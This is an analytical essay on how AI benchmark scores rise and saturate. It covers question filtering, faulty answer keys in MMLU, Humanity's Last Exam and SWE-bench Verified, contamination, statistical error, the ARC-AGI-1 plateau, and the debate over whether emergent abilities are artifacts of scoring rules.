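Something similar seems to have happened with Humanity's Last Exam. Exact-answer questions make up about three quarters of the test, and the filter rejected any that o1 solved, yet o1 scored 8.0 percent on the finished version. Phan and colleagues attribute these nonzero scores to randomness in the models' answers. The effect was much smaller than in the example, probably because several models had to fail each question, which is a little like requiring one model to fail it several times. Reviewers also revised some questions after the filter, and a different model graded the final answers, which may have contributed. The published scores come from running the models again, so they start at these higher values instead of an artificial zero.

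Contributors could also have unintentionally strengthened the effect. If someone rewords a question until every model fails, some of the final failures will be due to chance, and the wording they keep may be no harder than the original.

The filter can also distort comparisons between models. Suppose a rival model also scores 26 percent on the original 1,000 questions, but which questions it finds easy is unrelated to which ones the first model finds easy. Filtering then doesn't make the set harder for the rival, so it still scores about 26 percent on the remaining 740 questions, compared with 18 percent for the model used to filter them. The two models are equally able, but the rival appears to be well ahead, and if it came out a few months later, the gap would look like progress.

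Filtering changes the shape of the curve even when no luck is involved. The earlier 100-item test had 2, 14, 34, 34, 14 and 2 items in its six steps of difficulty. If the best model already solves the three easiest steps, removing those 50 items leaves 34, 14 and 2. If models then improve by one step a year, the score on the shortened test rises from 0 to 68, 96 and 100 percent. On the full test, the same models' scores would rise from 50 to 84, 98 and 100 percent.

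Scores on the shortened test rise quickly from the start. The first year looks like a breakthrough because most of the remaining questions were only slightly too hard for models when the designer chose them. Discarding the questions that current models can solve guarantees a low first score, but the test will stay hard for long only if it also has many questions well beyond current models. It is hard to know in advance how difficult those questions need to be. FrontierMath's organisers expected scores to stay under 5 percent for years, but scores passed that level within months.

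### How tests leave the charts

Selection continues after a benchmark is published. As models improve, they solve the easy questions first, so fewer questions still separate one model from another. Researchers then replace the test with a harder one, a cycle that *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) calls a treadmill. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) gives the example of MMLU-Pro, which added harder questions once the top scores on MMLU had bunched together. It also lists Humanity's Last Exam among the newer tests, but notes that these tests have different goals and don't fit on a single scale of difficulty. The ARC Prize Foundation planned 2026 as the last year of its ARC-AGI-2 contest, and Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4 is due in early 2027. An updated version of Humanity's Last Exam is also planned, for researchers to use once models near the top of the original.

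This turnover can make a chart of many benchmarks misleading in two opposite ways. Suppose models score 5 percent on every test in its first year, 50 percent in its second and 95 percent in its third, after which a new test replaces it. On the log-odds scale, that is a steady improvement of about 2.9 units a year. If one new test is introduced each year, the three tests in use always have scores of 5, 50 and 95 percent, so their average stays at 50 percent. Someone who followed only the average would conclude that AI had stopped improving. Someone who looked at the separate curves would see each test go from nearly impossible to nearly solved in two years, and might conclude that AI was advancing in sudden leaps, even though ability rose at the same rate throughout.

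Keeping retired tests in a chart avoids the flat average, but the choice of tests can still skew the chart. Researchers have less reason to keep reporting a benchmark on which nobody makes progress, and people who make charts tend to pick well-known tests. If most well-known tests are ones that models went on to beat, the chart will show too many steep climbs and too few long flat lines.

Many people also believe that benchmarks stop being useful sooner than they used to. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* says a cycle that once took years now takes months. The ARC-AGI series fits this description. The first version was useful from 2019 to 2024, scores on the second rose from 3 to 91 percent in under two years, and scores on the third reached 99.9 percent with memory features in about six months. But three tests are a small sample, and *EvalSafetyGap* treats the general claim as unproven.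 Testing it would require defining useful life in advance and collecting dated scores for many benchmarks.

Benchmark lifetimes can seem to be shrinking when they aren't, if the average includes only benchmarks that have already worn out. Suppose researchers publish three benchmarks every year, which last one, three and five years. By 2026, all three from 2020 have worn out, after an average of three years. Only two from 2022 have worn out, after an average of two years, and only one from 2024, after one year. The average seems to have fallen by two thirds because it leaves out the longer-lived recent benchmarks, which haven't worn out yet. A fair comparison would include them, for example by measuring what share of each year's benchmarks wore out within 18 months.

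### Tests built from real work and human exams

Some benchmarks take their questions from material written for other purposes, such as the problem reports in SWE-bench and the practice exam questions in MMLU. Nobody adjusted the difficulty of these questions based on how AI models performed, so a low starting score is better evidence that models were bad at the task.

Starting scores vary. A benchmark can start near zero without filtering out problems that models can already solve, as SWE-bench did when Claude 2 scored 1.96 percent. On MMLU, the largest GPT-3 model scored about 25 percent even on a scale where random guessing scores zero.

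Even here, the low starting score partly reflects selection, because researchers decide which exam or kind of work to turn into a benchmark and have little reason to publish one that models already pass. If Claude 2 had solved 80 percent of the problem reports, the team might well have looked for harder ones. But researchers who select a whole test rather than individual questions keep the easy questions along with the hard ones, and they don't include any question only because a model got it wrong by chance.

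Filtered and unfiltered tests should differ mainly at the bottom of the curve. Scores on an unfiltered test with a wide spread of difficulty would rise gradually as models solved the easy questions, while scores on a filtered test would either jump at once or stay flat for a long time, depending on how far its questions were beyond current models. The curves should look alike at the top, where few unsolved questions remain on either kind of test. Scores did flatten near the top on SWE-bench Verified and MMLU, and also on AIME, an exam with new problems written every year for school students, not for AI.

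The speed of the climb is harder to compare. The best score on SWE-bench Verified took about two years to go from 33 to 96 percent, while the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 went from 24 to 91 percent in roughly one. This is weak evidence that tests designed to defeat AI have steeper curves, because the ARC-AGI-2 contest offered large prizes for systems built specifically to solve its puzzles. Those puzzles also all have the same format, which may have helped many of them be solved at about the same time. The two climbs also cover different periods, and models may have been improving faster in the later one. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, which examined 60 benchmarks, notes that it remains unclear why some saturate quickly while others still distinguish between models.

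A better comparison would run the same models, old and new, on both kinds of test and measure how much more ability a model needs to raise its score from 20 to 80 percent on each. The pace of AI progress would then not affect the result, so any difference would come from the questions.

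## What happens near the top of the scale

When models score near the top of a benchmark, many of the few questions they still miss are faulty. Some have a wrong answer key, some are ambiguous, and on programming tests the grading program may reject correct code. Even a flawless model would lose points on such questions, so the highest achievable score is often below 100 percent.

### How many questions are faulty

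In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Leang and colleagues reviewed 100 questions from each of the test's 57 subjects. Fourteen experts checked whether each question and its options were clear, whether exactly one option was correct, and whether the answer key named that option. More than 9 percent of the 5,700 questions failed. The estimated error rate for the whole test, whose subjects differ in size, was 6.49 percent.

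Virology was the worst subject, with faults in 57 of its 100 sampled questions. About a third of the 100 had a wrong answer key. In college chemistry, some questions that ran over several lines in the original source were copied incorrectly, which turned part of the question into option A and dropped option D.

A faulty question doesn't always cost a point, because a model's answer may match the key anyway:

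*accuracy = (1 − f) × s + f × m*

Here f is the share of faulty questions, s is the model's accuracy on sound questions, and m is the share of faulty questions on which its answer matches the answer key. A flawless model (s = 1) would score 93.5 percent on MMLU if it never matched a faulty key, and 95.1 percent if it matched a quarter of them, as a random guesser would. An Anthropic model scored 92.67 percent on a translated MMLU. If the translations kept the original questions and keys, it may have had only a point or two left to gain.

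In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) measured how many points models lose to badly written questions and wrong answer keys. They ran several leading models on questions from 15 older benchmarks and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They then removed the badly written questions and corrected the wrong keys to produce "platinum" benchmarks, on which a score of 100 percent should be possible. Their counts of faulty questions are minimums, because the method misses any faulty question on which every model matched the key.

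| Benchmark | Questions checked | Faulty questions | Average errors per model before cleaning | Average errors after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (arithmetic word problems) | 300 | 30 | 18.8 | 4.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 300 | 27 | 10.1 | 5.2 |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 200 | 5 | 16.6 | 15.0 |

On GSM8K, the average model lost only about five points out of 300 on the 27 faulty questions, so its answers must have matched the key on roughly 22 of them. The practical ceiling was therefore about 98 percent; it would have been 91 percent if the model had lost a point on all 27. On SVAMP, models lost a point on about half the faulty questions, which puts the ceiling near 95 percent.

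Faulty questions caused more than half of the models' errors on eight of the 14 benchmarks that Vendrow and colleagues could compare before and after cleaning. Some of the remaining errors are the models' own, although people often blame them all on the tests once a benchmark saturates. For example, one Winograd question says that stirring coffee with a pen was a bad idea because "it got full of ink", and asks what "it" was. Most of the models tested in early 2025 got this wrong.

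### The last few points

Suppose a test has 100 questions, the answer key is wrong for five of them, and the best model always loses those five points. Its score rises from 90 to 93 percent.

| | Errors before | Errors after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 questions | 10 (10%) | 7 (7%) | 30% |
| The 95 sound questions | 5 (5.3%) | 2 (2.1%) | 60% |

The raw scores show only half of the improvement. The distortion grows as the model approaches 95 percent, the score at which it would make no real errors. Once models reached that score, the chart would stay flat however much they improved, and anyone who assumed a ceiling of 100 percent would think progress had stalled five points short of it. Converting the scores to log-odds wouldn't fix this unless the conversion used the true ceiling.

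### Why faults gather among the hardest questions

Filtering out questions that AI models answer correctly makes faulty answer keys more common among the questions that remain. If a question's key is wrong, a model that gives the correct answer is marked wrong, so the question passes the filter.

Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong answer keys, and the filter rejects 80 percent of the 950 sound ones. That leaves 190 sound questions and, if no model's answer happens to match a wrong key, all 50 faulty ones. The share of faulty questions rises from 5 to 21 percent. The filter for Humanity's Last Exam was about this strict, letting through fewer than one in five attempts.

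Human reviewers then had to catch the faulty questions in Humanity's Last Exam, but they spent only a few minutes on each and didn't have to check the answer fully, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for scientific research, compared the biology and chemistry answers with published research and judged about 29 percent of them wrong or misleading. In a later check by Phan and colleagues, experts disagreed with 15.4 percent of answers overall and 18 percent in biology, chemistry and health. Experts can also be mistaken, so these percentages are not exact error rates.

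A larger audit came from the Chinese technology company Alibaba. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) accepted 668 of the 2,500 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and could not settle the other 689. Some revisions changed only the worked solution, which doesn't affect scores, so the figures don't mean that almost three quarters of the test was faulty.

GPT-5.2's score on the text-only questions rose from 33.4 to 43.3 percent after the revisions. On the questions whose wording or answer had changed, it rose from 14.4 to 52.5 percent. If scores on the unchanged questions stayed the same, about 26 percent of the questions had such changes (the first gain divided by the second). In that case, a flawless model might score below 80 percent on the original test.

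Zhai and colleagues used model answers to find suspect questions and sometimes to suggest repairs. Human experts made the final decisions, but the revised answer keys could still favour the answers that models tend to give.

Faults were also common among the hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, even though OpenAI had worked with software developers to remove them before releasing the benchmark. For a second audit, OpenAI picked 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, choosing ones that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4 percent).

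In 49 of these tasks, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions over details the task never specified. One task required a particular function name that its description didn't mention. In another 26, the tests were too wide and checked for features that weren't in the description. For example, one description covered a single bug, while the tests covered three. The other seven had different problems.

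If all 82 faulty tasks were impossible, no model could score above 83.6 percent. The record was just below that limit when OpenAI published the audit, but it later reached 96.0 percent. A model with that score has solved about 480 tasks, including at least 62 of the 82 faulty ones. Either many of the faulty tasks were solvable, or models had information about the tests' requirements that the tasks didn't provide.

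### Reaching the top by memorization

Contamination means that test questions, or close copies of them, are in a model's training data. The model can then reproduce an answer it couldn't have worked out. If a model can solve 80 percent of a test's questions by itself and has memorized the answers to a random half of them, it will score 90 percent:

*0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 80% = 90%*

OpenAI found signs of this on SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from public code. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. The tests for one task required a setting called edit_only, which the task description didn't mention. The model's written reasoning described the setting as part of a later version of Django, the software the task was about.

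OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test three models from different companies for memorized details of every task, with up to 15 turns of questioning each. For some tasks, all three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem. Given a short snippet of one task's description, GPT-5.2 produced the correct fix, including the names in the code. OpenAI also found evidence that models were more likely to solve tasks that were in their training data, but it didn't estimate how many points this added to their scores.

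Faulty answer keys can help detect memorization, since a model that answers correctly should lose marks when the key is wrong. Gema and colleagues found that models scored lower on faulty MMLU questions than on sound ones in most subjects. In professional law and formal logic, some models scored as high or higher on the faulty questions, which may mean that they had been trained on the answers. Some of these scores could have arisen without memorization, because many of the law questions omit that they are based on United States law, which a model can easily infer.

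Keeping a test private doesn't fully prevent the problem. *ARC-AGI-3* explains how a developer could have a model invent millions of puzzles similar to those in the earlier ARC-AGI tests, solve them, check the solutions and train on the results. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether deliberately or not. Its evidence includes a test in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly used ARC's number code for colours, although the prompt had not explained it.

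This suggests that ARC puzzles were well represented in the training data, but it doesn't show how much they raised the score. Training on similar puzzles also isn't the same as memorizing answers. A student who practises on hundreds of old exams gets better at that exam, though the grade may exaggerate how well the student would do on an unfamiliar one.

### Gains too small to measure

Chance can hide the last gains even on a test without faults or contamination. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a sample from a larger pool of possible questions. A different sample would have given a slightly different score, and the standard error measures the typical size of that difference:

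*standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)*

The standard error of a benchmark score is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is accuracy and n is the number of questions. For 90 percent accuracy on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, the standard error is 2.1 points, so the same model could plausibly score anywhere from about 86 to 94 percent. Running the model many times averages out the random variation in its answers, but not the variation due to which questions the designers included.

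The standard error shrinks near the top, but the room for improvement shrinks faster. It falls from nearly five standard errors at a score of 90 percent, where ten points remain, to only two at 98 percent, where two points remain.

Testing two models on the same questions makes the comparison more precise, since only the questions that one solves and the other misses can separate them. GPT-6 Astra missed about eight questions on GPQA Diamond. Suppose its successor solves five of those and makes no new mistakes. If the models were equally good, each of the five differences would be a coin toss, and all five would favour the same model about 6 percent of the time, just above the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance. With six differences, the probability falls to about 3 percent.

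The successor would have to eliminate six of the eight remaining errors, without adding any, for its lead to be statistically significant. If three of those eight questions had faulty answer keys, even a flawless model might not get six more marked correct.

Many published rankings separate models whose scores do not differ significantly. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software tool for checking such differences, re-analyzes a public comparison of several models. After correcting for the number of comparisons, it finds that a third of the gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant. It also notes that repeated answers to the same question are not independent evidence, and that accounting for this can more than triple the standard error.

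### Studies of saturation

*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva et al., 2022), which predates ChatGPT, was the first large study of how benchmark scores level off. It covers results from 3,765 benchmarks in image recognition and language processing. Of these, 654 had enough record-setting results to trace at least one curve, and a clustering program sorted the 1,079 curves into three groups by shape. The record rose fairly steadily in 460 curves, rose early and then almost stopped in 378, and stayed nearly flat for a long time before a sudden jump in 241.

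Ott and colleagues list three possible reasons for a halt: the technology may have stopped improving, researchers may have lost interest, or the test may have reached its ceiling. Readers can't tell from the shape of the curve which reason applies. The study also treated the best reported result as the top of the scale, so a curve could count as levelling off near its maximum even if that maximum was far below 100 percent.

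*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* uses a stricter definition. A benchmark is saturated if its top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are near the ceiling. To measure the first condition, the researchers took the gap between the best and fifth-best models and divided it by the standard error of that gap, giving a ratio R. The saturation index is then:

*index = e^(−R²)*

The study's index is close to 1 when a benchmark's top five scores are bunched together and close to 0 when they are far apart. Of the 60 widely used language benchmarks in the study, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which the researchers call high, and 14 of those reached 0.9.

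These counts depend heavily on how the index treats the number of questions in a benchmark. To stop a few huge benchmarks from dominating the results, the researchers used the square root of that number, so a test with 198 questions counts as if it had 14. If the best model scored 96 percent on such a test and the fifth-best scored 93 percent, the index would be high, at 0.88. With the actual number of questions, it would be low, at 0.18. When the researchers used the actual number for all 60 benchmarks, the ranking from most to least saturated stayed similar, but only 18 percent of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five categories. The finding that nearly half were saturated is therefore much less secure than the ranking.

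Benchmarks seem to saturate early. Among those less than two years old, 42.9 percent were saturated, compared with 54.5 percent of those more than five years old. This difference was not statistically significant on its own. But when the researchers considered many properties together, a benchmark's age and its number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation. The effect of the number of questions follows partly from how the index is defined, because a larger test has a smaller standard error and therefore a lower index for the same gap.

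Keeping questions private made no measurable difference to how long a benchmark lasted, though only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. It also didn't matter whether models chose from a list of options or wrote their own answers. Benchmarks written by experts seemed to last longer, even compared with others of about the same age.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* uses "stagnation" instead of "saturation" for cases where top models have similar scores well below the ceiling. The index can't separate the two because it uses the best score so far in place of the true ceiling. The distinction matters because a plateau below the ceiling is evidence about the models, provided the questions are sound and the models attempt them.

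### The ARC-AGI-1 plateau

ARC-AGI-1, the first of the coloured-grid puzzle tests, had a long plateau of this kind. It came out in 2019, and the best entry in a 2020 contest solved about 20 percent of the hidden tasks. By early 2024, the record was only about 34 percent, even though, according to Chollet and colleagues, developers had scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold in the meantime.

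The record then rose quickly:

| Date | System | Score on ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Best contest entry | about 20% |
| Early 2024 | Best system | about 34% |
| Late 2024 | Best contest entry | 53.5% |
| December 2024 | Preview of OpenAI's o3 | 75.7% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% |
| August 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% |

The scores come from more than one hidden set of tasks, so small differences between rows mean little. Faulty tasks can't explain the plateau. People needed about 30 seconds on average to solve a task, and contest programs had together solved 49 percent of the private tasks in 2020. Later scores confirm that nearly all the tasks were solvable.

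The plateau was better evidence of the limits of one method than of the future of AI. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), the organisers' report on that year's contest, concluded that progress towards general intelligence had stalled between 2020 and early 2024. It argued that bigger models had memorized more without getting better at unfamiliar problems. Its claim about model size has held up well. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, as of March 2026 even the newest language models did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 if they had to answer without first working through the problem.

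The method changed in 2024, when some contest entries adjusted the model to each new puzzle during the test and o3 generated long chains of reasoning before answering. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* describes five years of small gains followed by a breakthrough that took six months. Nothing in the flat curve indicated that such methods were coming, so someone who had extended the trend in early 2024 would have missed the breakthrough.

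Scores for language models alone were even less informative because they stayed near the bottom of the scale. They rose from zero for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5 percent for GPT-4o in 2024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). The plateau between 20 and 34 percent was stronger evidence of a real obstacle, because smaller improvements should be enough to change scores in that range.

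Greater ability explains only part of the jump in late 2024. OpenAI had trained the o3 preview on three quarters of the public practice tasks, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. Using 172 times as much computing power also raised the preview's score from 75.7 to 87.5 percent, at a cost of about $4,560 per task, compared with about $5 for a person. A year later, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5 percent for $11.64 per task. The o3 that scored 53 percent was a different version from the preview, released in 2025.

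ARC-AGI-1 scores have flattened again, this time near the top. Green Flag Digital's *August 2026* (2026), which copies scores from the official leaderboard, lists 97.5 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 96.5 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On a set of 100 tasks, the size used to test o3, that gap equals one task. The same two models' scores were far apart on ARC-AGI-3.

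## How the scoring rule bends the curve

The shape of a benchmark curve depends partly on the scoring rule. If two researchers score the same answers from the same models, but one gives a point only for a completely correct answer and the other gives credit for each correct part, the first researcher's curve will stay near zero for longer and then climb more steeply.

### All-or-nothing scoring

Many benchmarks give no credit for a nearly correct answer. On SWE-bench, an edit that fails a single test earns the same score as no edit.

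Suppose an answer takes ten steps, and a model has the same chance p of getting each one right, independently of the others. The chance of a fully correct answer is then p^10.

| Accuracy per step | Score on ten-step answers |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

Raising per-step accuracy from 50 to 80 percent adds less than 11 points to the score, while raising it from 80 to 99 percent adds almost 80.

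If per-step accuracy follows a logistic curve in ability, the all-or-nothing score on a ten-step task also follows an S-curve, but a later and steeper one. It reaches 50 percent 2.6 units of ability after per-step accuracy does, and it rises from 10 to 90 percent over 3.2 units instead of 4.4. If models improved by one unit a year, the ten-step score would reach 50 percent 2.6 years later than per-step accuracy, and its rise would look more like a breakthrough.

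Real steps are rarely independent or equally hard. If a model gets every step right on half the tasks and 80 percent of steps right on the other half, its average per-step accuracy is 90 percent. It scores about 55 percent, rather than the 35 percent the formula predicts, because its mistakes are concentrated in half the tasks. A model that corrects its own mistakes also beats the formula. One that gets worse as a task goes on scores lower than its accuracy on the first step would suggest.

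### The dispute over emergent abilities

The scoring rule is at the centre of a long argument about whether language models gain abilities suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not predict it. On a test of short arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion.

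Neither GPT-3 nor Chinchilla did better than random guessing at any size on Word in Context, a test of word meanings. GPT-3's developers suggested that the model's design might be the cause. Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM later did better than guessing without the design changes they had proposed.

Wei and colleagues already suspected that scoring partly explained the jumps, since requiring an exact match could hide gradual gains. On six tasks, the probability that small models gave to the right answers rose with model size, even while their scores stayed near chance. But jumps also appeared on classification tasks, which don't require long answers, so Wei and colleagues considered this explanation incomplete at best.

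Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, took the suspicion much further. They assumed that a model's chance of producing each token (a word, part of a word or a few digits) correctly improves smoothly with size. If an answer has L tokens and all must be right, then:

*accuracy ≈ (chance of getting one token right)^L*

This is the ten-step formula with L steps, and the researchers acknowledged that its independence assumption is false. They tested its predictions by having four GPT-3 models, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. Under exact matching, accuracy on answers of four or five digits jumped as the models grew. The researchers then rescored the same answers by edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer,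 and found a steady improvement instead of a jump.

Small tests had also made weak models look completely incapable. A model that gets one sum in 1,000 right has about a 90 percent chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 sums. With more test questions, even the smallest GPT-3 model scored above chance.

Schaeffer and colleagues next looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, and found jumps under at most five of its 39 preferred scoring rules. Exact matching and multiple-choice accuracy accounted for more than 92 percent of the emergent abilities in a list that Wei had compiled by hand. That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how often each rule was used, because a common rule would account for more cases even if it were no more likely to produce jumps.

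Comparing scoring rules directly on the same tasks is more convincing. The researchers took tasks where LaMDA's multiple-choice accuracy jumped and switched to the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from complete certainty in the right answer, and the jumps disappeared. The researchers also created jumps on purpose, using small networks that compress and reconstruct photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but the ability seemed to appear suddenly when they counted a photograph as reconstructed only if its error was below a chosen cutoff.

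These experiments show that a scoring rule can create a jump, but not that every jump arises this way. Schaeffer and colleagues said that language models might still have emergent abilities.

Some jumps remain when the scoring rule changes. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists several, including ones in modular arithmetic and in translating phonetic transcriptions. It also criticizes the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to detect jumps in BIG-Bench, which divides the range of scores by the typical step between one model and the next. Four models scoring 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent would get a value of 8.5, too low to count as emergent, despite the jump from 20 to 90.

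Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models on the same data. On MMLU, accuracy stayed at chance until the training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell to about 2.2. The probability that models assigned to the right answer also began to rise at about that point. The Brier score started improving earlier, but that is weak evidence of earlier learning, because a model can improve its Brier score just by guessing less confidently.

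In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues offer an explanation that fits neither side very well. They trained small models of different sizes to add long numbers, repeating the training at each size from hundreds of random starting settings. At many sizes, the models split into a group that could add longer numbers than they had practised on and a group that could not. The share of successful models grew gradually with size. But researchers usually train only one model of each size, so a chart can jump when one model lands in the failing group and the next larger one lands in the successful group.

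The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact matching with a continuous measure of error. They also found two groups on MMLU after retraining 80 copies of a 500-million-parameter language model, each with its final layers randomly reset. One group scored near zero because it had not learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, while the other scored 25 percent or more. So some of the "emergence" on MMLU may come from learning the answer format.

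By 2026, few of the participants' original claims had survived in their strongest form. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey published in November, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. It cites sharp changes during single training runs, both in continuous measures and inside the models. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports one such case, where several continuous measures of a small model shifted abruptly at the same time. Researchers still can't tell in general which jumps in behaviour reflect a change in a model's internal workings. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, reasonably suggests that a claim of emergence is stronger if the jump persists across different metrics, prompts and subsets of the data, and researchers can find a mechanism behind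 it.

Another objection to treating these jumps as illusions is that the all-or-nothing score may be the one people care about. Wei's *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* gives the example of asking a chatbot for 15 + 23. The user wants 38, and partial credit for 37 would be of little use. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares a model to an athlete in training, whose jump height increases gradually while the chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises sharply.

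The same essay points out that many real tasks need a long series of correct steps, and that people may not know how to divide a task into steps before they have solved it. A smooth per-step score would then be hard to construct and might not predict which tasks the next model will complete. A sudden climb on a progress chart can therefore be good evidence that models have become useful for a task without being good evidence that anything inside them changed suddenly.

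### Partial credit and probabilities

Partial credit makes the curve rise earlier. In the ten-step example, a model with 80 percent accuracy per step would score 80 percent instead of 11. Partial credit also tends to raise the floor, because bad answers usually contain something right. If SWE-bench gave credit for each test passed, a model that changed nothing would earn points for every test the original code already passed. The ceiling stays at 100 percent, but models get close to it sooner.

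Whoever designs the scoring rule also has to decide how to divide partial credit. If the correct answer is 38, then 37 and 98 are equally close by edit distance, since each has one wrong digit, but 37 is much closer by numerical distance. Two reasonable rules could therefore rank the same two models differently.

Researchers can score a multiple-choice question by the probability the model gives to the right option. Ordinary accuracy measures only whether that option has the highest probability. If its probability rises from 30 to 45 percent while the leading wrong option falls from 50 to 40 percent, the answer changes from wrong to right. A further rise to 99 percent increases the probability score but not accuracy.

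A model that spreads its probability evenly over four options scores 25 percent, the same as guessing under ordinary accuracy. A confidently wrong model can score lower. A model that always ranks the right option first can still gain by becoming more certain, so the curve can keep rising after accuracy has reached 100 percent. Using the logarithm of the probability removes the floor, because the score falls without limit as the probability of the right option approaches zero. The score still has a ceiling of zero, the logarithm of 1.

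Finer scores aren't always smoother. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) measured how closely scores on individual questions followed the amount of computing power used in training. They first scored each question by the probability the model assigned to the right answer, out of everything it could have written. On ARC Challenge, a multiple-choice test unrelated to ARC-AGI, about 90 percent of questions had a correlation above 0.75. When they counted only the probabilities of the listed options, the share fell to 40 percent, because the score now also depended on the wrong options, whose probabilities fluctuated as models grew. Switching to the Brier score made little difference, and switching to accuracy reduced the correlations further.

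### Repeated attempts

Some benchmarks let a model try each task several times. The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, then:

*pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k*

A model that solves a task 2 percent of the time has a 33 percent chance of solving it at least once in 20 attempts, so the curve starts to rise much earlier than it would with one attempt. The floor can also rise, because four independent guesses at a four-option question include the right answer 68 percent of the time. The ceiling rises only if extra attempts can earn points on faulty questions, for example by matching a wrong answer key by luck.

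Researchers usually run more than k attempts and calculate pass@k from all of them. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the standard formula, where N is the number of attempts, C is the number of successes, and each bracket counts the ways to choose k attempts:

*estimated pass@k = 1 − (ways to choose k of the N − C failures) / (ways to choose k of all N attempts)*

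If a model succeeds in 2 of 20 attempts, 8,568 of the 15,504 possible groups of five attempts contain only failures, so pass@5, the share with at least one success, is about 45 percent. According to the framework, pass@k also shouldn't be used to forecast what further training could achieve, because it describes the current model and doesn't predict or limit how a later one will perform.

The opposite measure, pass^k, is the chance that all k attempts succeed. If the attempts are independent, it equals p^k, so it bends the curve the same way a task with k steps does. A model that solves every task 99 percent of the time would then have a pass^20 of 82 percent. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) notes that attempts are often not independent, in which case the formula does not hold.

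*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) measured how much scores can differ between scoring rules by running models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. Kimi-K3 solved 93.9 percent of the tasks at least once, but only 17.6 percent in all 20 runs (pass^20). A chart of the first figure would suggest that the benchmark was nearly saturated, while a chart of the second would suggest that models had barely begun to solve it.

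The results also show that an average success rate can be misleading. GPT-5.2 succeeded on 46.3 percent of attempts, but it failed every attempt on 77 tasks and passed every attempt on 44. If each task had had the same 46.3 percent chance of success, the model would have solved nearly every task at least once and almost none 20 times in a row. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) therefore sorts tasks into those that a model solves always, sometimes or never. Extra attempts help with tasks the model sometimes solves, but not with those it never solves.

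### Three axes for one series

After choosing a scoring rule, a researcher still has to choose the chart's vertical axis. The record on SWE-bench Verified looks different on three common ones:

| Change in the record | Percentage points gained | Log-odds gained | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33.2% to 74.9% | 41.7 | 1.79 | 62% |
| 74.9% to 80.9% | 6.0 | 0.35 | 24% |
| 80.9% to 93.9% | 13.0 | 1.29 | 68% |
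| 93.9% to 96.0% | 2.1 | 0.44 | 34% |

The first gain was more than three times as large as the third in percentage points, about 40 percent larger in log-odds, and slightly smaller in the share of failures removed.

Ordinary accuracy counts every question equally. That makes sense for someone who wants to know how many tasks of this kind a model will complete. But it works as a measure of ability only if difficulty is spread evenly across the questions, which is uncommon.

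On the log-odds axis, each doubling of the odds of success counts as an equal gain. Going from 50 to 51 percent adds 0.04 to the log-odds, while going from 98 to 99 adds 0.70. This measures ability evenly only if accuracy is a logistic function of ability, and all-or-nothing scoring breaks that assumption. If per-step accuracy starts at 50 percent and improves by one unit of log-odds a year, the log-odds of getting all ten steps right rise by 3.8 in the first year, 2.1 in the second and 1.4 in the third, with later gains approaching 1.0. The chart would show a slowdown even though the models were improving steadily.

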